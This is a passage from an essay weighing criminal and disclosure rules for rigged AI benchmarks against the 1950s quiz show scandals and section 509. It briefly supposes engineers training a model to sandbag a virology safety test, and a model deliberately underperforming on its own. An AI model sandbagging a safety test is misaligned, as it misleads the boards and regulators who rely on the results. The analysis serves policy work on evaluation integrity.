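| Bank or encyclopedia, which vouched for the questions | Outside tester or auditor | Epoch AI checks scores and also wrote FrontierMath with OpenAI's money |
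| Local station, which held the federal license | No close counterpart | |
| Audience | Buyers, journalists and governments | |

The developer's position is the most unusual. When it tests its own model for dangerous skills, it writes or picks the questions, prepares the model, chooses the settings, marks the answers and decides whether the result allows a release, whereas Revlon had to work through an agency and a packager. The quiz show contestants Stempel, Hilgemeier and Snodgrass were outsiders who could take their stories to a newspaper or a prosecutor. Now the contestant is a model, and most of the people who know how the developer prepared and tested it are employees, or testers who have signed the developer's non-disclosure agreement.

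## The case for making deliberate rigging a crime

Fixing a quiz show was not a crime under New York or federal law in 1958. Prosecutors worked out in detail how producers had rigged the shows, then convicted contestants of lying about it. The argument for a criminal ban starts from that gap in the law, which Congress closed in 1960 with section 509. The section is short enough to apply clause by clause to a rigged AI test.

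### Punishing the lie

Hogan's office could question witnesses under oath before the grand jury. Most contestants who had taken the answers denied it, even though they risked prison for lying and would have faced embarrassment but no charge for admitting it. Some later accounts put the number of witnesses above 200 instead of about 150, but the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Quiz Show Scandals* (1997) also puts the number who committed perjury at nearly 100, as Hogan did. Joseph Stone, the prosecutor who ran the inquiry, was astonished that so many "well-educated people who had no trouble understanding what was at stake" would lie under oath. They feared losing their professional standing and their friends' loyalty as much as they feared the district attorney.

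The grand jury charged Freedman first. In November 1958 it indicted him on two counts of perjury for denying that he had given contestants the questions, and he faced up to ten years in prison, according to the Wisconsin State Journal's *Producer of TV Quiz Show Indicted on Charges of Lying*. He later recanted, and by his own account prosecutors dropped the case after four years.

Accounts say that 10, 14 or 20 contestants were charged, probably because they count different stages of the case. The authorities arrested 14 in October 1960, including Van Doren and Elfrida von Nardroff, who had won $220,500 on *Twenty-One*. Realtime1960s' *Van Doren Gets Suspended Sentence After Guilty Plea to Perjury* puts the total accused at 20. Ten of them pleaded guilty on January 17, 1962, to second-degree perjury, a misdemeanor punishable by up to three years in prison and a $500 fine. The judge, Edward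 Breslin, said their humiliation was evident in their faces and suspended every sentence. Nobody went to jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Fascinating Documentary on the '50s Quiz Show Scandals*. Time's *The Final Flashbulbs* reported that Van Doren was living quietly in Greenwich Village and writing for an organization that paid him well but left his name off the work.

All ten were contestants, so Enright, who had scripted *Twenty-One*, was not among them. By then, rigging had been a federal crime for sixteen months, but the Constitution forbids Congress to punish acts that were legal when committed.

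Perjury law gives people a strong reason to tell the truth once investigators have found them, but no reason to run an honest contest in the first place. It also applies only to statements made under oath, so it doesn't cover false statements in the blog posts and technical reports where AI developers announce their scores.

### What section 509 forbids

According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Congress rejected the House subcommittee's proposals for wider federal powers over television. It did pass a ban on rigging, whose key phrase, "purportedly bona fide", echoes the language of Robert Kintner, the president of NBC. The ban, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited practices in contests of knowledge, skill, or chance*, applies to "any person" who acts "with intent to deceive the listening or viewing public" and does one of five things:

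1. Supplies a contestant in a purportedly bona fide contest of intellectual knowledge or skill with "special and secret assistance" that arranges the outcome in whole or in part.
2. Persuades, bribes, intimidates or otherwise causes a contestant to hold back knowledge or skill, with the same effect on the outcome.
3. Engages in "any artifice or scheme" for the purpose of arranging the outcome. This clause also covers games of chance.
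4. Produces, broadcasts or sponsors a program, or offers it to a station, while knowing or having "reasonable ground for believing" that someone has done or is going to do any of these things.
5. Conspires with others to do any of them, if at least one of the conspirators takes a step toward it.

The drafters seem to have worked from the hearings. The ban on special and secret assistance clearly covers Enright's visit to Stempel with the question cards, and the ban on making a contestant hold back clearly covers his order that Stempel lose to Van Doren. The scheme clause covers producers like Jurist, who fitted the questions to the contestants. It is the easiest clause to violate, because a scheme to arrange the outcome is illegal even if it fails.

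The clause on producers, broadcasters and sponsors addresses the excuse many executives had offered, that they never asked how the popular contestants kept winning. "Reasonable ground for believing" is a much lower standard than knowledge. But the words "with intent to deceive" come before all five clauses, so a sponsor who had reason to suspect rigging and simply didn't ask might avoid conviction, because a prosecutor apparently also has to show that the sponsor meant to deceive the audience.

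The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing law has since raised the maximum fine for any federal crime of this grade to $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for a company, or twice the money gained if that is more. Contestants who lied to the grand jury about the rigging had faced up to three years in prison, longer than the maximum Congress set for the rigging itself.

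The U.S. Congress' *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* (1960) also gave the FCC a quicker remedy against stations. A station that broadcast a contest it had reason to think was rigged owed the government up to $1,000 a day, capped at $10,000 for the violations in any one notice. The FCC only had to send a written notice and let the station reply, though a station that refused to pay could demand a full trial.

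### How lawyers have read it

Courts have hardly interpreted section 509. Brietigam (2019), in *Keeping it Real*, found no appellate decision that discussed it at length, and relied instead on FCC files and a 2007 article by the law professor Kimberlianne Podlas. Podlas reads "intent to deceive" as requiring that the person set out to deceive the public, so carelessness or conduct that merely happens to mislead is not enough. Podlas also argued that the deception has to affect the result, so secret help that does not "might be unethical, but might not be illegal".

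Intent is hard to prove because a producer can nearly always give an innocent reason. In the first season of the reality show *Survivor*, broadcast in 2000, the contestant Stacey Stillman was voted off after the executive producer, Mark Burnett, discussed strategy with two other players. Stillman sued, alleging that Burnett had steered their votes to save an older player whom the audience liked. Burnett acknowledged the conversations but said they were routine, and that producers often raised voting scenarios to get players to talk openly on camera. The dispute was therefore about Burnett's intent, and the parties settled before a jury could decide it.

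Brietigam argues that the law leaves producers free to steer their shows in view of the audience. To keep a contestant who is good at sliding puzzles, for example, they could make the next challenge a sliding puzzle. Viewers see the contestant win it unaided, so in Brietigam's view nobody has deceived them.

This seems too generous. *The $64,000 Question* did much the same thing when it asked experts about what they already knew, and Congress had just heard weeks of testimony about it. Whether picking a puzzle deceives viewers depends on how the show presents the choice. It deceives nobody if viewers know that the producers invent the challenges as they go along, but it does if a card-sorting machine and two armed guards suggest that nobody is choosing the questions to suit the contestant. A developer that picks its own benchmarks and says so is like the *Survivor* producers, while one that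 claims to have followed a fixed testing plan but secretly dropped the tests that went badly is closer to *The $64,000 Question*.

### The enforcement record

Brietigam found that, as of 2019, prosecutors had never charged anyone under section 509. The FCC files that Brietigam obtained through a freedom-of-information request covered nine investigations between 2000 and 2017. More than half concerned radio giveaways. In those cases the FCC usually relied on a separate rule requiring stations to run contests "substantially as announced", and the penalties were generally modest.

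The case most like the 1950s scandals involved *Our Little Genius*, a quiz show for gifted children that Fox planned to launch in 2010. A father told the FCC that, days before his son was due to appear, a member of the production staff had called to go over possible topics. The caller stressed that the boy should know the British name for a sixty-fourth note (a hemidemisemiquaver) and the Italian names of the three piano pedals, and then listed the pedal names. The father thought he had probably heard the answers to at least four questions. After he raised concerns about how the staff prepared the questions, the producers canceled his son's appearance. The FCC sent out subpoenas, Fox withdrew the show before the first broadcast, and the agency dropped the investigation.

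One investigation did lead to a conviction, but not under section 509. A promotions coordinator at the Seattle radio station KVI ran a daily draw for $1,000 and secretly picked people who had agreed to give her half. The station's accountants noticed that several winners had never filed tax forms, and when the station followed up, one of them explained the scheme. Police arrested 15 people. Local prosecutors charged only the coordinator, with theft under state law, and she received probation and had to repay $14,000. The station made a "voluntary contribution" of $7,000 to the US Treasury and agreed to train its staff.

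People who think a show has cheated them cannot sue under section 509 either. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a former *American Idol* contestant's attempt to use the section to cancel his contract. The section might not have covered a singing competition anyway, since the FCC had already dismissed a complaint about a comedy contest in Cleveland on the ground that stand-up comedy is not an intellectual skill.

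Producers and their lawyers have taken section 509 seriously, even though it looks like a dead letter. Contestants on *Our Little Genius* signed an agreement saying that rigging was a federal offense and requiring them to report anyone who proposed it. In a *Survivor* contract that leaked in 2010, contestants promise not to accept "special or secret assistance", a phrase taken almost exactly from the statute. *American Idol* used a similar warning, even though its lawyers could have argued that the law did not apply. With such warnings in the contract, a producer in Freedman's position could no longer tell a nervous recruit that this kind of help was just show business.

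### A stolen test

Suppose a developer called Calder wants to lead a public ranking based on 400 held-out mathematics problems. One of its researchers persuades one of the evaluator's contractors to share 40 of the problems and their answers. Calder's head of research approves training on them. The company then announces that its new model solved 64 percent of a set of "unseen" problems.

Without the leak, the model would have solved 60 percent. Having memorized the 40 stolen problems, it gets all of those right, and it still solves 60 percent of the other 360:

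score = (40 + 0.60 × 360) / 400 = 256 / 400 = 64%

The best rival model scored 62 percent, so the theft moved Calder from second place to first.

If the law also covered contests that were not broadcast, a prosecutor could consider charges against the researcher, the contractor, the head of research and Calder itself, since "any person" includes a company in federal law. The head of research knew that the word "unseen" was false, which would make it much easier to show an intent to deceive. If Calder had announced only the 64 percent score, the prosecutor would have to rely on the reasonable but weaker argument that readers naturally assume a model has not trained on a held-out test. An employee who wrote the announcement in good faith would have committed no crime.

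The ranking is purportedly bona fide because the evaluator presents it as a fair comparison, and solving mathematics problems is surely an intellectual skill, even by the FCC's strict standard. The 40 problems were special assistance because no rival had them, and secret because Calder hid them. Ordinary contamination, such as SWE-bench's, is neither special nor secret, because any developer could have used the same public code.

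It is less certain who the contestant is. Section 509 doesn't define the word, and Congress was plainly thinking of people. A court might treat the model as the contestant, or it might decide that Calder was the contestant, having entered its product, and that the contractor had assisted Calder. The scheme clause avoids this problem because it doesn't mention a contestant.

Podlas's requirement that the deception affect the result causes a different problem. Calder's cheating meets the requirement because it took first place from a rival. But if the best rival had scored 58 percent, Calder would have come first without cheating, and its lawyers could argue that the deception didn't change the result. That defense might work for a quiz, where the point is who wins, but it makes little sense for a benchmark, because buyers also look at the size of the lead, which cheating would have tripled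 from two points to six.

The evaluator could also be liable. Suppose the contractor confesses and hands over the list of 40 leaked problems. If they are about as hard as the rest, an honest model that solves 60 percent of such problems would have a probability of 0.60^40, or roughly one in 750 million, of solving all 40. An evaluator who saw that Calder's model had done so and kept the score on the leaderboard would have reasonable ground for believing that Calder had cheated. An investor in Calder who didn't know about the leak would not have that ground.

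The conspiracy clause applies earliest. The offense is complete once the researcher and the contractor have agreed on the plan and the contractor has copied the file, even if the training fails and the score doesn't change.

### Ordering a contestant to lose

The clause on holding back was meant to prevent defeats like Stempel's. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, he led Van Doren 16–0 at one point in their fourth game and could have stopped and won $32,000. He played on as instructed and, when asked the Academy Award question, answered *On the Waterfront* instead of *Marty*. If section 509 had existed, Enright would have committed a crime by telling him to do this. Stempel would not have broken that clause, which covers only the person who causes a contestant to hold back, though he might have been guilty of conspiracy. Louisiana's law, *Corruption of participants or referees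 in contests; penalty*, also forbids the participant to take a reward for holding back.

Now suppose Calder has a model with enough knowledge of virology to fail a safety test, and failing would delay its release. The engineers train it to answer the test's questions wrongly, and Calder reports that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. This is sandbagging on the developer's orders. Section 509 covers holding back caused by persuasion, bribery, intimidation "or otherwise", and the last two words are broad enough to include training. The case is very similar to Stempel's, in which someone with a stake in the result told a contestant who knew the answer to give a wrong one.

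However, many companies deliberately train their models to refuse dangerous questions, and such a model is also holding back what it knows. This deceives nobody if the developer describes its safeguards openly, but it may well mislead people if the developer reports the refusals as proof that the model doesn't know the answers. The clause on holding back does not contain the word "secret", so only the intent to deceive distinguishes a crime from a safety measure.

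If Calder instead got its low score by using poor tools or too few attempts, nobody would have caused the model to refrain from anything, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the scheme clause. If the model deliberately scored badly without any person wanting it to, there would be no human offender.

Section 509 also fits safety tests badly because it protects only the listening or viewing public. A false safety result is more likely to deceive the developer's own board, an outside reviewer or a government agency, and the public may never see the score. Yet the argument for a criminal penalty is strongest for safety tests, because a model wrongly cleared by a test for biological or hacking skills could help someone do serious harm, whereas viewers of *Twenty-One* lost little more than their faith in the program.

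### What a new statute would have to define

As written, section 509 does not cover AI leaderboards. It applies only to contests "broadcast by a radio station" (which in this law includes television) that offer a prize of money or something else of value, announced during the broadcast. A leaderboard appears on a website, and the winner usually gets only publicity. The law does not even cover cable television, and courts are unlikely to extend it to leaderboards because they read criminal statutes narrowly.

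Section 509 has applied to at least one test of an AI system. In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two former champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* for a first prize of $1 million. Anyone who had secretly given Watson the clues in advance would have risked a year in prison. Doing the same on a modern benchmark would not violate section 509, even though the developer has far more money at stake.

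Several states have broader laws that could serve as models for a new one. Pennsylvania's, which FindLaw reproduces, makes it a crime to bribe or threaten a participant or official, or to tamper with "any person, animal or thing", in order to prevent a "publicly exhibited contest" from following its rules. It does not mention broadcasts or prizes. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Rigging publicly exhibited contests* (2017) also covered contests that had only been advertised. The Connecticut Statutes' *Participation in a rigged contest* (2026) also covers anyone who knowingly sponsors, produces or judges a rigged contest. In AI, that would include an evaluator who knew about the rigging.

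Calder could conceivably have broken laws like these already, since a leaderboard is arguably a publicly exhibited contest and a model certainly counts as a thing under them. But lawmakers wrote these laws with sports in mind, and a court might well decide that they apply only to sports.

Under the state laws, cheating means breaking the contest's rules, which is a more precise test than whether the contest was "bona fide". But the test only works if the contest has rules, and Meta broke none of Arena's by testing 27 private variants. A similar statute for AI evaluations would leave each evaluator to decide what counts as cheating. The law would in effect be lax wherever an evaluator had lax rules or had customers among the companies it ranks.

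A new federal ban would probably have to combine the two approaches. It might forbid anyone who intends to deceive buyers, investors or a public authority from secretly giving a model access to test material that the evaluator has withheld, or from secretly causing a model to show less ability than it has. The drafters would need to treat the reported score as the outcome, so that a developer who would have won anyway could not escape liability. They would also need to set a minimum size of effect, or someone could go to prison for leaking two questions out of 400, which would raise a score by at most half a percentage point. And they would have to say how much a developer must disclose for its help to stop being secret, since a line in a technical appendix may satisfy a lawyer without informing any buyers.

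### The case for it

No legislator or advocacy group appears to have proposed making it a crime to rig AI tests. California probably came closest with SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models. Early versions required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they had complied with the bill's safety rules, so a knowingly false certificate could have been a crime. After the industry objected, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replaced this with civil penalties, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill. The perjury clause would have had the same limits as Hogan's prosecutions, since it punished lying to the state rather than rigging a test.

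The best reason for a criminal ban is that it applies to individuals. Shareholders pay a company's fines, and a large developer could treat even a fine of several million dollars as a marketing expense. But an employee sentenced to a year in prison would have to serve it personally. That threat would matter most to junior staff, whose help a rigger needs. Almost nobody refused Freedman, partly because he could tell them that everyone in television did this. If training on stolen questions were a federal crime, an engineer would find it much easier to refuse a manager who asked for it.

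A criminal ban can also protect people who report rigging, even if prosecutors never use it. In December 2012 David Hester, a regular bidder on the cable show *Storage Wars*, sued the producers and the A&E network for more than $750,000 (Campbell Law Observer, *"Storage Wars" Lawsuit Uses an Old Statute*). Hester said they had fired him for complaining that staff planted valuable goods in the storage lockers up for bidding, which he believed was illegal under section 509. A&E replied, correctly, that section 509 does not apply to cable. But according to Brietigam, the judge stressed that Hester only had to prove that the producers had fired him for reporting a reasonable suspicion, not that they had broken the law. The case settled and Hester went back to the show. If rigging AI evaluations were a crime, a developer's non-disclosure agreement would be less likely to stop someone from reporting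 it, because courts are generally unwilling to enforce contracts that prevent people from reporting crimes.

Finally, police and prosecutors can demand evidence that outsiders cannot. A reader of Calder's announcement cannot find out what the model trained on, but a prosecutor with a search warrant could read the training records and the research head's email.

### The replies

Researchers could reasonably object that the threat of prosecution would make them more secretive. Much of what the public knows about contaminated and broken benchmarks comes from developers who published awkward findings about their own results, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. If rigging were a crime, a company's lawyers might advise it not to look for test questions in its training data or to disclose any it found. University groups would worry too, since they have at least as much contamination and less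 money for lawyers.

Requiring intent would partly protect honest researchers, because accidental contamination would not be a crime, and Congress could also protect anyone who promptly corrected a score. But an innocent researcher might still spend a year under investigation before a prosecutor accepted that the contamination was accidental. The danger would be greatest under a rule that punished people for having "reasonable ground for believing" that someone else had cheated. Strange results are common on leaderboards, and an operator who had to treat each one as a possible crime might stop listing unusual models. Limiting the offense to people who knew about the cheating would remove most of that fear. But it would also excuse anyone who made their wishes clear and asked no questions, as Revlon's executives claimed to have done.

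The First Amendment sets a further limit, because it protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to claim a military medal falsely. Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The six justices who voted to strike down the law gave different reasons, but four of them said the government may punish false claims made to obtain money or other valuable things. The next year, Congress passed a narrower law that covers only people who lie about medals to get money, property or some other tangible benefit.

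A ban on rigged AI tests could follow the same pattern. Calder's announcement would be easy to prohibit because Calder sells its model, and the Court has long held that misleading advertising has no constitutional protection. A graduate student who exaggerated a score to impress people at a conference would be more like Alvarez. A law against secretly obtaining and using the questions would also be safer than one against the announcement, since copying a stolen file is not speech. Section 509 itself mainly punishes what people do behind the scenes in order to deceive.

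Brietigam doubts that even television still needs such a law. Viewers in the 1950s had a few channels and believed what they saw, whereas most people now expect reality shows to be staged. The ban also applies only to broadcast networks, which compete with unregulated cable and streaming. One could make a similar argument about leaderboards, which the researchers interviewed by Sadeghi and colleagues already distrusted. The argument is much less convincing for safety tests, because a board that has to decide whether to release a model can't dismiss a false result as entertainment.

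The lack of prosecutions has two possible explanations. Section 509 may have deterred rigging so well that prosecutors have had little to do. The warnings in contestants' contracts and Fox's decision to withdraw *Our Little Genius* as soon as the FCC began asking questions support this. Or perhaps the big networks would have behaved much the same without the law, having seen what the scandal did to them, while small-time riggers like the one in Seattle had never heard of it. Both are probably true to some extent, but we can't tell from the record how much each explains.

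AI would be harder to police than television. Several leading developers are in China, beyond the practical reach of American prosecutors, and a ban that bound only their US competitors would make comparisons between Chinese and American models less reliable. The Seattle case also suggests that prosecutors prefer a familiar charge when they have a choice. Prosecutors there could show a jury where the $1,000 checks had gone, and didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive KVI's listeners. A prosecutor with Calder's emails might likewise charge the researcher with stealing trade secrets.

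## The case for requiring disclosure

Eight months before rigging a quiz became a federal crime, Frederick Ford, one of the seven FCC commissioners, proposed a milder remedy that would let producers keep scripting their shows as long as they told the audience. A scripted contest is just a kind of play if everyone knows it is scripted, so on this view the quiz shows were fraudulent only because the producers kept the scripting secret.

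### Ford's announcement

Broadcasting (1960) printed the text of Ford's rule, dated January 14. The rule covered television programs in which "the appearance of a bona fide and extemporary game" was "of special significance". A station could not show one if someone had arranged the outcome, or if anyone acting for the station, producer, sponsor or advertising agency had given contestants information or instructions to influence it. The station could still show such a program if it broadcast an announcement "dispelling the impression of genuineness" at the beginning and end. The wording could vary from show to show, but it had to make clear that viewers were not watching a spontaneous or genuine match.

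The FCC could not regulate the networks directly, as its *Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1960) explained, so Ford also needed an indirect way to reach them. His rule would have denied a license to any television station that dealt with a network unless the network had promised to supply the announcements. A network was worth little without its affiliated stations, so it would have had to agree.

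Ford argued that the public has a right to know what it is watching. He cited as legal authority section 317 of the Communications Act, which already required stations to say who had paid for a broadcast. This was a weak basis, because the quizzes had never hidden who paid for them. Viewers could hardly miss the sponsor's name, as Kielbowicz and Lawson (2004) point out in *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting*, but those watching *Twenty-One* didn't know that Enright had scripted the outcome.

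In some ways Ford's rule was stricter than section 509. It applied even if there was no prize and nobody meant to deceive, and as drafted it held the station at fault even if it knew nothing about the rigging. The rule technically allowed rigged quizzes, but it would have ended the big-money ones. Few people would have followed Van Doren for 14 weeks if an announcer had told them each time that the producers had given him the answers.

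On February 5 the FCC published Ford's draft for comment. At the same meeting it approved two draft bills to make payola and deceptive broadcasts crimes, Broadcasting (1960) reported. All three networks supported Ford's rule, according to Television Digest (1960), and ABC said it was ready to give its stations the promise he wanted. CBS asked for narrower wording because some panel shows gave panelists hints meant to confuse them. In March the FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, resigned after a congressional committee learned that he had again vacationed on the yacht of a station owner whom the FCC regulated. Eisenhower replaced him with Ford.

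Even so, the FCC probably never adopted the rule. Congress passed section 509 in September, and the *Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1961) credits new legislation with helping the agency deal with fixed quizzes but doesn't mention a rule on announcements. The agency's modern guidance on contests doesn't mention one either. But part of Ford's idea survived in section 509, because a producer who tells viewers that a contest is scripted commits no crime.

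### Announcing who paid

Congress passed disclosure rules in 1960, but they were about money. The House subcommittee had moved on from quizzes to payola, undisclosed payment for putting something on the air. Typically a record company paid a disc jockey to play its songs. At the time, Section 317, which dated back to a 1927 law, required an announcement only when the station itself was paid, and the money often went to someone else. Kielbowicz and Lawson describe a department store that paid the producer of *The $64,000 Question* $10,000 to accept as a contestant one of its employees, who would mention the store on the air. The stations presumably did not know.

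Stations could also lose track of who was behind a program as it passed from one to the next. In 1958 the National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, paid a Washington television station to make daily film summaries of Senate hearings on a strike at the Kohler plumbing company. The association then gave the films to other stations. The script named the Washington station as the source and did not mention the association. A Minneapolis station sent the summaries to one in Fargo, which relayed them to others in North Dakota. The FCC decided that even the last stations in the chain should have asked where the films came from, but it only put a note in their files.

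In section 508 of the amended act, the U.S. Congress tried to make the information travel with the program. If the section had applied to the department store's $10,000, it would have worked like this:

1. The store and the producer would each have had to report the payment before the broadcast, to the producer's employer, to whoever had ordered the program or to the station.
2. Anyone who then supplied the program to someone else would have had to pass on what they knew about the payment.
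3. The station would have had to announce the payment as if it had received the money itself.

Stations also had to use "reasonable diligence" to get this information from their employees and the people they dealt with directly. Failing to report a payment carried the same maximum penalty as rigging a quiz, which was a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. But section 508 doesn't mention an intent to deceive, so a prosecutor mainly has to show that someone made or took a payment and didn't report it.

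The FCC had already found that it could learn a good deal by asking stations directly. In December 1959 it asked every station what it had broadcast in return for undisclosed payments over the previous 13 months. Only 59 percent reported no such broadcasts. The FCC said it would consider the replies when licenses came up for renewal, and by June 1960 it was holding up nearly 500 renewals, almost half of them at least partly over payola or unnamed sponsors. Stations had a strong reason to take the question seriously because they could lose their licenses.

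Deciding which payments were worth announcing was harder. In March 1960 the FCC said that even free records required an announcement, and stations protested that they would have to keep interrupting the music. The FCC received about 500 comments. At the industry's convention the next month, five commissioners gave four different interpretations of their own notice. Congress overruled the FCC by exempting things that a supplier provided free or almost free for use on a program, unless the program drew more attention to them than that use required.

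A House committee gave 27 examples to show when broadcasters had to disclose payments or gifts. Broadcasters' representatives had helped write them, and Broadcasting (1960) reprinted many. A manufacturer could supply a refrigerator for a kitchen scene without an announcement, but the broadcaster had to make one if the understanding was that an actress would say, "Donald, go get the meat from my new X refrigerator." A critic could accept free theater tickets, but 40 tickets counted as payment for a review.

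AI evaluators would need a similar line. They can't test a model without using it, so free access for that purpose is like the critic's ticket. If a developer gives an evaluator ten times as much free computing as the test requires, and the evaluator uses the rest for its own research, that is more like the 40 tickets.

### Publishing the rules of the contest

The rule the FCC usually relied on in the radio giveaway cases dates from the 1970s and covers contests that stations run themselves. Stations must run each contest as announced and disclose its "material terms" fully and accurately. These terms generally include who can enter, what the prizes are worth, how the station picks the winners and how it breaks ties. The duty to disclose begins when the station first tells the audience how to enter. No description of the contest may be false or misleading about a material term, even unintentionally.

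This rule suits a leaderboard better than Ford's does because it applies to honest contests too. A leaderboard's operator would have to say beforehand how many private variants a developer may enter and how it chooses the score to publish, and then follow those terms. Complying also takes little time or money. The estimates in the FCC's *Section 73.1216, Licensee-Conducted Contests* come to about ten hours and $300 a year for each of some 20,500 stations. Documenting an AI test would take longer, but the evaluator must already know most of what it would have to write down.

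### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so that no model could have trained on them. Epoch said leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. In December, OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model and announced a score of just over 25 percent.

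Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch to keep this quiet until OpenAI unveiled o3. An Epoch contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

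Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. Epoch had kept back a separate set to check scores independently. OpenAI had promised not to train on the rest, but only in what Besiroglu called a "verbal agreement". OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it had used the problems in training o3. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know what advantage OpenAI had received.

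There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and a company can have good reasons to pay for a hard test, such as learning what its model can't do. But the mathematicians could have refused to take part, or asked for a written promise, if they had known who the client was. Readers of the 25 percent score also had no way to tell that the company reporting it held most of the answers.

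Epoch has since been much more open. It explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that OpenAI would not get the solutions to 50 of them. In 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems and kept 20 of them from OpenAI. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the unpublished ones in January 2026, the model solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it had, one would expect the model to do better on those. Because Epoch had disclosed which problems OpenAI had, outsiders could see that this result was reassuring.

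### What the rules of 1960 would have changed

Ford's announcement might not have applied to FrontierMath. His rule covered information that someone gave a contestant in order to influence the outcome, and OpenAI could have said that it wanted the problems only for testing. A rule for AI would work better if it depended on who has seen the questions, whatever their reasons.

A rule like section 317 would have applied more easily. Epoch would have had to name OpenAI as the funder when it announced the benchmark in November, about six weeks before the o3 demonstration. Under an equivalent of section 508, OpenAI and Epoch would both have had to report the payment to anyone who was going to publish the results. They would not have had to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, because section 508 requires disclosure toward the audience, not back to the people who supply the material.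 The mathematicians would have found out in November with everyone else, too late for those who had already submitted problems. An AI version should therefore require disclosure to contributors as well.

A disclosure law would have made the biggest difference to OpenAI's contract with Epoch. OpenAI could hardly have insisted on secrecy if the law required Epoch to name its funder, and Epoch, which needed the money, would not have had to persuade OpenAI by itself.

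Even full disclosure of the funding would not have shown how OpenAI got its 25 percent score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, and it scored only about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better scaffold or a different selection of problems. Buyers who expected a model that scored 25 percent needed to know about those differences at least as much as who had paid for the test.

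### What California and New York require

Two states have passed disclosure laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what results they would treat as dangerous and how they use outside testers. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

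When one of these companies releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must then describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This rule is easier to enforce than section 509 because the state doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. A false report like Calder's on its virology test would almost certainly break it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have all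 these duties.

The law also protects employees who report a violation or a serious danger to the public, whether they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent these reports, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for them. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed test answers in the training data might not qualify, and neither would an outside contractor like the one who complained about FrontierMath.

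New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, which it did in early 2026. The act requires publications similar to those required in California and also forbids false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section, so staff would have to rely on the state's general labor law, though that law also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

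Neither law would have applied to the secrecy over FrontierMath, because a mathematics score is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. The laws require developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their safety tests, but not who paid those outsiders or whether the developer could stop them from publishing. Neither state has the power to evaluate a model itself, as the European Commission does. The laws make it risky to lie about a safety test but leave developers a good deal of freedom over what to test and how much to disclose.

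### What a useful notice would contain

Section 317 requires the announcement to come with the broadcast, not in a document that the audience would have to request. The equivalent for an AI test is a sentence next to the score. For FrontierMath it could have read: "OpenAI paid for this test and has most of the questions and answers." The details could go in a public file, much as the FCC's 1944 rules required stations to name the group behind a political program on the air and keep a list of its leaders on file. The file should cover at least these points:

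- who paid for the test, who owns the questions, and whether the developer could delay, edit or block the results
- which questions and answers the developer had seen, when it received them, and what it had promised in writing about their use
- how many versions of the model the developer tried, and how the ones it didn't publish scored
- whether the tested model is the same one that customers get
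- the scaffold, the number of attempts, the computing power and any tasks left out
- how the developer searched its training data for the questions, and what it found
- for a safety test, what result would have delayed the release, and whether the model answered wrongly or refused to answer

Most of these points are based on problems that have already occurred. Their importance would vary by test, and a university group with a small model should be able to leave most of them out. But a developer that uses a score to sell a model or justify its release should have the answers available, and readers would want to know if it doesn't.

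### Can a label make things worse?

Ford's rule would have allowed a station to broadcast a completely rigged contest. Similarly, a developer could admit in small print that it had trained on every question in a test and still print its 97 percent score in large type. The disclosure might then make a worthless score look respectable.

A 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore gives this worry some support. People guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When the researchers disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt the guessers had been given fair warning. The guessers allowed for some of the bias but not enough, and ended up worse off than guessers who weren't told about it.

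However, those guessers had no other source of information and no way to punish a bad adviser. An AI developer's readers include competitors, journalists and leaderboard operators, who can compare its score with other results and refuse to repeat it. Disclosure is probably most useful to these people, who can then warn everyone else. Its usefulness also depends on what the developer has to admit, because readers who learn that it trained on the answers know to ignore the score, but those who learn only that it paid for the test have to guess how biased the score is.

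### Labels that nobody reads

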